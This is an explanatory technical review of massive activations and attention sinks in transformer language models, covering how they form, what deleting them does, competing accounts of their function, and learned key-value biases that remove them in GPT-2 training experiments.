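# Explicit attention biases and gates for transformers without massive activations: what has been tried and whether performance is preserved

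## What are massive activations and attention sinks?

Massive activations are a few extremely large numbers inside a trained language model. Researchers have found them in nearly every large model they have examined. In a given model, they appear in the same few places with nearly the same values whatever the input text. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while a typical value is 0.2. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention from many parts of the model even when it carries no useful meaning. Massive activations and attention sinks tend to occur at the same tokens.

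### The parts of a transformer

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in LLaMA2-7B), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For each token in the text, the model holds a list of numbers called the token's hidden state (4,096 numbers in LLaMA2-7B). Each position in the list is a feature dimension, and each number is an activation.

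The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA2-7B. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a large number that one layer adds stays until a later layer cancels it.

In the usual design, called pre-norm, each block works on a normalized copy of the hidden state, which has been rescaled to a standard size. The Llama models normalize with RMSNorm, which divides every value in the hidden state by the root mean square of all the values, then multiplies each dimension by a learned scale. The block adds its unnormalized output to the original hidden state, so nothing limits how large the hidden state can grow.

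When a hidden state has one huge value, this rescaling shrinks all the others to nearly zero. Suppose 4,095 of the values are 0.2 and the remaining one is 2,000. The root mean square is about 31, so the next block receives 64 for the huge value and about 0.006 for each of the others.

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in LLaMA2-7B. From each token's normalized hidden state, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $i$, which gives one score $s_j$ per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

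$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_m}}$$

The head's output is the average of the tokens' values under these weights.

A head's attention weights always sum to one, and only the differences between scores matter. If three tokens all score −5, each gets a third of the attention, just as if all three had scored 5. So even when no earlier token is relevant, the head must still distribute its full weight. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks in which this leftover weight collects on uninformative tokens.

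A linear layer computes y = Wx + b. It multiplies the input x by W, then adds b, a constant called a bias term that is the same for every input. The attention formula above has no bias term, so its output is always a mixture of the values of tokens in the text.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, such as the entries of W, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. Validation loss measures how well this worked by averaging −log p over text held out from training, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Downstream accuracy is the score on tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions, and it and perplexity do not always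 improve or worsen together.

### Massive activations

The term "massive activations" comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun et al., 2024), which loosely defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden states. In practice, there is rarely much doubt about which activations qualify. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the tenth largest is 45.7, the hundredth largest is 10.6 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at that layer, and at most four of them are massive.

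In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in feature dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token of the text and the first period or newline. A text therefore has four of them, or two if it contains no period or newline. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

The values also barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141. By contrast, an activation that ranked around the top 1% by magnitude averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, about four times the size of its mean. This constancy is the first hint that massive activations act as a bias term.

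Other models differ in the details:

- LLaMA2-13B has massive activations at the first token only, with a largest value of 1,264 against a median of 0.4.
- Mixtral-8x7B reaches 7,100 against a median of 0.3, and also has them at delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".
- LLaMA2-70B has values above 15,000.

The identity of the first token has little effect on whether it develops massive activations. Shangwen Sun et al. (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested the vocabulary items of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, and in every model more than 98% of them developed massive activations. The same items rarely did so in later positions.

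Newer models still have massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found them in all six models they examined, which came from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, traced them through 12 public hybrid models of up to 397 billion parameters. In these hybrids, many layers replace softmax attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, and the massive activations peak just before each remaining softmax layer.

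Not all LLMs have massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found none in OLMo-2-7B. In Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models, they found them only when the input began with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models place before the text.

Massive activations differ from outlier features, which earlier work on model compression had described. If the hidden states at one layer are laid out in a table with a row per token and a column per feature dimension, an outlier feature is a whole column with large values at many tokens, while a massive activation is a single cell. Mingjie Sun et al. checked whether the two overlap, using the earlier definition of an outlier feature as a dimension with magnitudes above 6.0 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 such features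 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a dimension with massive activations.

### Attention sinks

A massive activation is a number in a hidden state. An attention sink is a pattern in the attention weights: a token that receives much of the attention whatever it means. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned this into a measurement. Take a text of $T$ tokens, and let $A^{l,h}_{i,k}$ be the attention weight that token $i$ places on token $k$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The average attention that token $k$ receives in that head, from itself and everything after it, is

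$$\alpha^{l,h}_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} A^{l,h}_{i,k}$$

The sink ratio for token $k$ is the share of all heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads each,

$$\text{Sink}^{\varepsilon}_k = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left(\alpha^{l,h}_k > \varepsilon\right)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$, and they mostly look at the first token. They say plainly that no principle picks out the best threshold. It is a demanding one, though: if every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first token of 64 would receive an average of about 0.07.

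On ordinary text, 92.47% of heads pass the threshold in LLaMA2-7B, 97.49% in Mistral-7B and 99.02% in LLaMA3-8B, compared with 77.00% in the older GPT2-XL. Random strings of tokens lower the share only slightly, for example to 91.23% in LLaMA3-8B. But when the text is one token repeated 64 times, the share falls to zero in the Mistral and LLaMA models. All the copies then have the same hidden state, including the massive activations, and attention spreads out among them.

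Sink ratios from different papers are not always directly comparable. Gu and colleagues found that the ratio tends to fall as the text gets longer, so ratios should be compared at the same $T$. Shangwen Sun et al. keep $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$ but count a head if any token in the first half of the text passes the threshold, not just the first token, so small differences between the two groups' numbers mean little.

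Massive activations and attention sinks are closely linked in released models. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the first token and the first period from layer 3 onwards, immediately after massive activations appear at those two tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested the link in LLaMA3-8B by removing the one feed-forward output that creates the massive activations at the BOS token, and the sink disappeared at every depth. This experiment used an already trained model, however, and a model trained with a different design can form sinks without massive activations, so the two need to be measured separately.

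### What happens when researchers delete them

Massive activations cause problems when a model runs with low-precision numbers, because a few huge values make it hard to represent the small ones accurately. In Gemma 3, they overflow a common 16-bit format. Attention sinks also make a model harder to explain, because an attention map with most of its weight on a meaningless token shows little about where the model gets its information.

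Mingjie Sun et al. tried removing the massive activations from LLaMA2-7B by setting the four values to zero at layer 2, where they first appear, and letting the rest of the computation continue. Perplexity on WikiText, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, went from 5.47 to infinity. Mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, below the score of about 40% expected from random guessing. Zeroing four activations with magnitudes near the median did no harm.

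They then set the four values to their averages over 100 other texts instead of to zero. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Similarly, in LLaMA2-13B, zeroing the values raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their averages left it at 4.88. The models therefore depend heavily on these values, but the values' variation from text to text has no visible effect on performance, so they act like bias terms.

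Two models from one family are weak evidence for a general claim. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on a much wider set of models. The table shows some of their WikiText perplexities, with a BOS token at the start of the text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
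| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The right-hand column supports Mingjie Sun et al. throughout: a constant does as well as the real value in every one of these models. The middle column does not. Zeroing ruins Mistral-7B, moves Falcon-2-11B only slightly and leaves OPT-6.7B where it was. (For LLaMA-2-7B the result is 8,977 and not infinity. The infinity was probably a numerical overflow, and either figure means that the model has stopped predicting text in any useful sense.)

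Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models break, only a weak pattern. The damage tends to be worst where the massive activations rise sharply within the first few layers, stay flat, and drop sharply at the end. In Falcon-2-11B, they grow in several steps instead. The pattern may reflect the test as much as the models, because the test zeroes values only at the layer where they first appear. If a model keeps adding to them in later layers, much of the large value may come back. Su, Sun and colleagues used a more thorough deletion on six hybrid models, zeroing the four largest values at the input to every softmax attention layer. Mean downstream accuracy fell by between 21.9% and 63.6% of its normal level.

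### Deleting them is not the same as never forming them

Deletion tests show that at least LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B depend on their massive activations once trained, but don't establish whether these models could have been trained to work without them.

Deleting a parameter from a trained model can break it even if a model trained without that parameter would work just as well, because the other parameters have learned to work with it. For example, suppose a linear layer is trained on data that follow y = 2x + 5 and learns W = 2 and b = 5. Deleting b makes every prediction wrong by 5. But if the input had included an extra entry that always equals 1, a layer with no b could have learned the 5 as part of W and fitted the data perfectly.

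In a transformer, far more of the network has adapted to the constant. Every layer after the second in LLaMA2-7B trained with those four massive activations present, and its queries and keys adapted to them. Without them, heads that used to concentrate their attention on the first token have to spread it over tokens with real content, and they add the resulting mixture to hidden states that never contained it during training.

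Gu and colleagues saw the same effect with constants they added deliberately. They trained small models in which each head had an extra learned key and value to attend to. These models had no massive activations, and their validation loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the standard design. Removing the extra keys and values after training caused a significant drop in performance. This drop doesn't show that a good model requires them, because the standard model performed about as well without them.

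To test whether massive activations are necessary, Shangwen Sun et al. trained seven-billion-parameter models with and without them on 100 billion tokens of text. After training, the standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. A version with rearranged normalization had a largest activation of 92, below the threshold for a massive activation, and a perplexity of 10.0.

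## Why does a transformer build massive activations?

In the Llama and Qwen models that researchers have studied in detail, massive activations come from one or two early feed-forward blocks. Their main effect is that normalization turns every token carrying them into almost the same vector, which attention heads can use as a fixed reference point. Researchers largely agree on this mechanism but not on what the heads use the reference point for. Four accounts describe its function, and a fifth explains the size of the activations by how gradients flow back through the model during training.

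### How a massive activation forms and disappears

Shangwen Sun et al. count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, which gives LLaMA2-7B 64 blocks. Its massive activations enter at block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2. The Llama models use a feed-forward block of this form:

$$z = \text{SiLU}(Gh) \odot Uh, \qquad F(h) = Dz$$

Here $h$ is the token's normalized hidden state, $G$, $U$ and $D$ are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\text{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ is close to $x$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for very negative ones. For the tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so the block multiplies two linear functions of $h$ together and its output is quadratic in $h$. In each feature dimension $k$ with massive activations, a single direction $s_*$ dominates the result:

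$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k \, (s_* \cdot h)^2$$

The block's weights fix $\lambda_k$, which is very large in these dimensions. The output grows with the square of the token's component along $s_*$, which is close to zero for most tokens.

The affected dimensions all have nearly the same $s_*$, which explains why their massive activations appear together and in fixed proportions. The measurements by Mingjie Sun et al. fit this well. In LLaMA2-7B, the second-largest value averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83, or 5.5% of the mean. The percentage is the same for the largest value, as expected if both values are multiples of the same squared quantity.

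The first token ends up along $s_*$ because of its position. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it gives itself a weight of exactly 1 in every head, and its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own normalized hidden state. In trained models, this function moves almost any first token towards $s_*$.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the same route independently. They point out that averaging vectors with different directions partly cancels them, so an unmixed output tends to be longer. If all value vectors have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of $c$ with each other, the expected squared length of a head's output is

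$$c + (1-c)\sum_j a_j^2$$

where the $a_j$ are the attention weights. The sum is 1 for the first token and smaller for any token that spreads its attention. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the first layer's attention output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 sixty-four positions later. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which blocking a token in the middle of the text from attending to earlier tokens was enough to turn it into a sink.

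In some models, the attention sink depends on more than position. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token, the sink ratio of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 93.69% to 89.40%, but that of Mistral-7B fell from 87.45% to 1.87%. They attribute the difference to Mistral's training with a sliding window, in which later tokens cannot attend to the start of the text, so the model learned to rely on the BOS token itself.

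Periods and newlines develop massive activations in a similar way to the first token. In the early layers, many heads put most of a period's or newline's attention weight on the token itself, whatever came before it. Its attention output therefore contains little from other tokens, as with the first token.

Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so massive activations persist once they appear. The middle blocks barely change them because the values they add to the same dimensions are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B this happens at block 62. In Qwen3-8B, the massive activations appear at block 14 of 72 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the abrupt rise to a single layer, and links it to that layer's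 normalization and weights.

The quadratic step makes large activations build up quickly, but they can form without it. Shangwen Sun et al. trained seven-billion-parameter models that either replaced the feed-forward block with a single linear layer or used only attention blocks. The largest activations were 688 and 637 respectively, compared with 3,818 in the standard model. In both variants, the values built up gradually over several layers. The quadratic step therefore can't be the only reason large activations exist.

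### What normalization does to these tokens

A hidden state might have 4,096 values, of which one is 2,600, another is 1,500 and the rest are 0.2. The squares add up to about 9,010,000, almost all of it from the two large values. Dividing by 4,096 and taking the square root gives a root mean square of 46.9. Normalization divides every value by 46.9, so before the learned scale is applied, the two large values become about 55 and 32 and each of the others becomes about 0.004.

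A second token might have the same two large values but −0.2 everywhere else. Without the large values, the two hidden states would point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. The large values raise the similarity to 0.99996. Similarly, in LLaMA2-7B, the tokens that develop massive activations differ from each other before block 4 and have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

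A head computes a token's key by multiplying this normalized vector by a weight matrix. Since only two entries matter, the key is approximately

$$k \approx 55\,w_a + 32\,w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the matrix that belong to the two large dimensions. The same holds for the value. Whatever the first token was, the head sees almost the same key and almost the same value, as if they were learned parameters of the model.

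In a head with an attention sink, the queries of ordinary tokens point in roughly the same direction as this fixed key. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is unusually short, so its high score comes from its small angle with the queries. In LLaMA2-7B, scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so this difference is enough to give the sink most of the attention. For example, if the sink scores 1 and 50 other tokens each score −4, the sink receives 75% of the attention.

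Making the large values larger does little beyond a certain point. Doubling both large values in the example leaves the 55 and the 32 unchanged and halves the 0.004. Consistent with this, when Shangwen Sun et al. turned off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 but the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%.

### Splitting the attention output in two

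Mingjie Sun et al. split a head's output for token $i$ into a part from the set $C$ of sink tokens and a part from all the others:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \in C} a_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} a_{ij} v_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ places on token $j$, and $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in LLaMA2-7B, $C$ contains "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly identical for every token in the text, and similar for other texts. The survey by Su and colleagues describes a later measurement of the same sum, which pointed in a highly consistent direction across tokens in every head with a sink. That measurement used cosine similarity, however, which ignores length. The sink's contribution could keep its direction while its size changes from token to token.

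If the first token is the only sink, the split can be rewritten as

$$\text{out}_i = a_{i1} v_1 + (1 - a_{i1})\, u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the average of the other tokens' values, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Attention to the sink therefore does two things at once. It adds a multiple of the fixed vector $v_1$, and it scales down everything the head gathered from the rest of the text. Much of the disagreement about function is over which of these matters.

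### A constant to add, or a way to do nothing

Mingjie Sun et al. emphasize the added vector. They argue that attention heads need a constant term, which the attention formula lacks, so training stores one in tokens that have little other information to represent. The first token is suitable because every later token can attend to it, and periods and newlines are suitable because they carry little meaning.

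The best-known evidence that massive activations act as constant biases is that replacing them with their averages leaves performance intact. This shows that the activations are constant, but it doesn't show that their effect on the output is constant, because the attention weight a token places on the resulting constant key still depends on the token's query.

The competing view emphasizes the scaling down. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post that builds on work at Qualcomm AI Research, blamed the outliers on the rule that attention weights must sum to one. Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

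$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Three tokens that all score −5 then receive a total weight of about 0.02 instead of 1, and the head adds almost nothing. Miller had run no experiments but was "99.44% sure" that this would solve the outlier problem.

A standard head can do nothing by attending to a sink only if the sink's value vector is close to zero. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the pattern in a task simple enough to analyze completely. Each text is a string of characters that starts with a BOS token. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after "t", "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the one before that trigger.

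In a transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward block learned to handle the ordinary characters and the head learned to handle the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the character it had to copy. Everywhere else it was dormant, with most of its attention on the BOS token, whose value vector was close to zero. Removing the head's output ruined the copying but did not affect the ordinary predictions.

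Guo and colleagues also explain how training produces this pattern through two changes that reinforce each other. When the BOS token has a small value, moving attention to it removes noise from the other tokens, so its score rises. Once it receives a lot of attention, any nonzero value disturbs many predictions, so the value shrinks. When they replaced softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, the model learned the task equally well and formed no sink.

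Large models have heads like this. One head in layer 16 of LLaMA2-7B is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia text. This is good evidence that some heads switch off by attending to the sink, but not that every sink has this function.

The sink's contribution is nearly the same for every token, but this is consistent with both views, since a contribution close to zero would also be nearly the same for every token. A better test is to add an extra key whose value is fixed at zero. A head can attend to this key to output almost nothing, but can't use it to add a constant.

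The toy experiments are less informative about massive activations than about sinks. The one-layer model formed a sink without an unusually large hidden state. Large hidden states appeared only in models with at least three layers, and disappeared when Guo and colleagues replaced Adam, the usual training algorithm, with plain gradient descent.

### A gate, or a brake on mixing

A dormant head is an extreme case. In general, the factor $1 - a_{i1}$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and it differs from token to token. Writing out the softmax gives

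$$1 - a_{i1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_{i1} - L_i}}, \qquad L_i = \log \sum_{1 < j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score between token $i$ and token $j$. This is a sigmoid, the function that neural networks ordinarily use for gates. The gate opens when the other tokens score well compared with the sink and closes when they don't.

Shangwen Sun et al. argue that sinks serve this purpose. In their models, sinks almost disappeared when each head had a gate computed from the current token's hidden state, but not when the gate was the same for every input or depended only on position. In their survey, Su et al. report a similar interpretation from earlier work, which described these outliers as context-dependent scaling factors.

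Shangwen Sun et al. add that heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and suggest that the sink lets a head ignore distant text when it isn't useful. When they trained a model only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. However, they measured this ratio on 64-token texts, so the model may still have sinks at the context lengths it was trained on. Its largest activation rose to 38,470, ten times the standard model's, which is hard to explain if massive activations exist only to create the sinks that this ratio measures.

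Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, study the whole model instead of single heads. Every attention block mixes information between tokens. Over many layers and long texts, this repeated averaging can make the hidden states of different tokens so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. Attention to a sink slows this convergence.

A small change in one token can affect another token's final hidden state only up to a limit, which depends on the attention weights along every path between the two tokens. If a head places 80% of its attention on the BOS token, only 20% is left for all other tokens, so every path between ordinary tokens through that head becomes much weaker.

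To test this, they changed single words in texts for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token. This fits their account, but the test has the same weakness as the deletion tests, because Gemma 7B was trained with a BOS token. Owen and colleagues also found massive activations in that model only when a BOS token was present, so removing the token removes the massive activations too.

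The mixing account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero et al. found both patterns, with strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But the evidence on text length is mixed. In the models of Shangwen Sun et al., the sink ratio rose from 42.1% with a maximum training length of 256 tokens to 46.3% with 1,024, but was 46.0% with 4,096.

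*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. The normalization example suggests that massive activations could do this by reducing the first token's own content to almost nothing, since some of that content would otherwise pass to every token that attends to it. In one experiment, with massive activations entirely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector restored the attention sinks. This suggests that a sink needs a token that contributes little, and that massive activations are only one way to produce such a token.

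These three accounts overlap because a head that does nothing has a closed gate, and a closed gate also prevents mixing. They conflict most clearly with the idea that heads need a constant to add.

### Gradients that concentrate on the sink token

None of this explains why the values are so large. In the normalization example, replacing 2,600 and 1,500 with 260 and 150 gives normalized values of 55, 32 and 0.04. The next block would receive almost the same vector, so there seems to be little reason for training to make the values any larger.

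Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients. During training, the model computes for each internal value how the loss would change if that value changed slightly. These gradients flow backwards through the model, and they determine how training adjusts the parameters. Since a head's output is a weighted average of values, the gradient for the first token's value is

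$$\nabla_{v_1} = \sum_i a_{i1}\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for the head's output at token $i$. The same weights that carry information forwards carry gradients back. Each token distributes a total weight of one, so a token receives a total of one on average. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a first token that receives an average weight of 0.5 collects a total of 1,024. If the gradients from later tokens have a component in common, it adds up in proportion to this total. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel.

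Chen and colleagues measured the gradient at the input to the attention blocks in Llama, Qwen and GLM models and in smaller models of their own. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens, a pattern they call a gradient sink.

Here the size of the hidden state does matter. When a gradient passes back through RMSNorm, the normalization can multiply its length by at most

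$$\frac{\max_k |\gamma_k|}{\text{rms}(h)}$$

where $\gamma_k$ are the learned scales and $\text{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the hidden state. In the example, the root mean square is 46.9 with the two large values and 0.2 without them, so the large values make this limit about 235 times lower. With 260 and 150, it would be only about 23 times lower. On this account, massive activations protect the earlier layers from the gradients that pile up at the sink.

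The formula shows that large values would reduce these gradients, but not why training would produce them, since training minimizes the loss and not the size of the gradients. The evidence for that link comes from an experiment. Chen and colleagues added a step called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector $v$ by

$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}$$

where each head learns its own constant $C$. Long value vectors pass almost unchanged. Short ones, such as the sink's, shrink, and so do the gradients that flow back through them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the typical ratio between the first token's gradient and its neighbors' fell from 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks remained, while the first token's hidden state became much smaller.

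V-scale also changes the values, so this result alone doesn't show that the gradients are responsible. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another version that changed only the gradients. This version also kept substantial attention sinks, and the first token's hidden state shrank similarly.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that training dynamics help determine the size of massive activations. The modified model computes its outputs with the same formula as the standard one, so it has no new way to add a constant, close a gate or limit mixing. If any of those purposes required activations this large, the massive activations should have stayed. But the experiment covers only small Llama-style models, and Chen and colleagues don't rule out that the data, the training algorithm or numerical precision also contribute.

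Peng and colleagues describe another benefit of large values during training. A small change to a hidden state has less effect on its direction when the state is large, so the first token's normalized vector stays stable while the parameters change. Attention heads throughout the model can then learn to rely on that vector.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) connects the gradient account to gates. A gate on a head's output also multiplies the gradients that flow back through it. In a 410-million-parameter model, adding such a gate reduced the first token's value gradient from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average of the other tokens, and the paper's measure of massive activations fell from 320 to 67. Attention to the first token also fell, so this comparison can't separate the gate's effect on gradients from its effect on sinks.

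One result doesn't fit a simple version of the gradient account, in which stronger sinks always lead to larger massive activations. When Shangwen Sun et al. doubled the training text to 200 billion tokens, the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, but the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

### Which remedies each account predicts will work

Most attempts to supply the missing part directly add one of four things to each head. A key–value bias is a learned key and a learned value, which the head treats as one more token. A key bias is the same with the value fixed at zero. A sink logit is a learned version of Miller's extra 1 in the denominator. An output gate multiplies the head's output by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. The accounts make different predictions about which of these will remove massive activations:

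- If heads need a constant to add, the key–value bias should work and the other three should not, because they supply no constant. On a strict reading, even a fixed vector added to the head's output should be enough.
- If heads need a way to do nothing, all four should work, and the learned value in the key–value bias should be unnecessary.
- If heads need a gate that depends on the input, all four should again work, because the attention that goes to an extra key or sink logit also varies with the token. A fixed vector, or a gate with the same setting for every input, should fail.
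- If the model needs to limit mixing, anything that lets a head take less from other tokens should help. The ICML paper predicts that key–value biases, gates and changes to normalization will remove massive activations but largely leave the sinks in place. For gates, this conflicts with the results of Shangwen Sun et al. and of Kim and colleagues, in which the sinks shrank as well.
- If massive activations are a response to concentrated gradients, all four should work, because they either draw attention away from the first token or weaken the gradients that return to it. Changing only the gradients should work too, which none of the other accounts predicts.

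## How does a learned key–value bias remove massive activations?

A key–value bias gives each attention head a learned key and a learned value that belong to no token in the text. A head can attend to this pair instead of the first token, so training is less likely to turn the first token into a constant. Two groups trained small models with such a bias. Massive activations did not form, and the validation loss stayed within about 0.01 of the standard design's. One group found that a learned key works just as well with its value fixed at zero, so the heads probably don't need to add a constant to their output.

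### The formula

Mingjie Sun et al. give each head two extra vectors, $k'$ and $v'$, which have the same length as its other keys and values. They append $k'$ to the keys and $v'$ to the values, and leave the rest of the transformer unchanged:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \;\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and $d$ is the length of a key. Training adjusts $k'$ and $v'$ like any other parameters, and afterwards they are the same for every text. They would add only 18,432 parameters to the 124 million in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads with keys of length 64.

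The formula is easier to interpret for a single token. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score between token $i$ and token $j$, and let $s'_i = q_i \cdot k' / \sqrt{d}$ be the score between token $i$ and the bias. The share of token $i$'s attention that goes to the bias is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s'_i}}{e^{s'_i} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The extra term in the denominator shrinks the weights of all the real tokens by the same factor, so they keep their proportions. The head's output is therefore

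$$\text{out}_i = (1 - p_i)\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j + p_i v'$$

where $a_{ij}$ are the weights that ordinary attention would have given.

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens that each have a score of −2, and the bias has a score of 1. The exponentials are 0.135 for each token and 2.72 for the bias, so the bias gets 87% of the weight and each token gets about 4%. The head outputs mostly $v'$. A standard head with the same three token scores would output the average of the three values.

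Suppose one of the tokens is relevant and scores 3 instead. Its exponential is 20.1, so it gets 87% of the weight and the bias's share falls to about 12%. The head now mostly passes on that token's value, although $k'$ and $v'$ have not changed.

The name "bias" is a little misleading. Unlike the bias term of a linear layer, the fixed vector $v'$ has a weight $p_i$ that depends on the query and on the other tokens' scores. Increasing $p_i$ also reduces the total weight on the text tokens. If $v'$ is zero, the learned pair only scales the text tokens' contribution by $1 - p_i$, so it works purely as a gate.

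A standard head with a sink at the first token has an output of the same form, with the first token's key and value in place of $k'$ and $v'$. Massive activations keep that key and value nearly the same across texts, and Shangwen Sun et al. found that the resulting keys typically lie in a space of one or two dimensions. The learned $k'$ is constant by definition, so it requires no large numbers in a hidden state.

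This explains why a model with a key–value bias could work without massive activations, but only training such a model can show whether it still develops them.

### Three versions of GPT-2

Mingjie Sun et al. trained three models with NanoGPT, an open-source reimplementation of GPT-2 by Karpathy (2022), using its recommended settings:

- a standard GPT-2
- a GPT-2 with a learnable sink token, which is one extra token with a learned embedding, placed before every training text
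- a GPT-2 with a key–value bias in every head, where $k'$ and $v'$ started as small random vectors.

After 50,000 training iterations, the standard model, the model with the sink token and the model with the key–value bias all scored 3.04 on the validation data. Only the model with the key–value bias had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer instead of jumping early on.

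However, some of the model's activations were still above 100, according to a review on Graphcore's research blog. This meets only one of the two criteria for a massive activation, which must also be around 1,000 times the median.

The model still had an attention sink, which was now the bias. Mingjie Sun et al. averaged the attention weights over 50 sentences of 30 tokens each and found that most of the attention went to the bias. The model learned this during training. If all scores were equal, as they roughly are at the start, the bias would receive only about 10% of the attention on average in sentences of that length. The bias also received most of the attention in the earliest layers, where LLaMA2-7B has no sink yet because its massive activations haven't formed.

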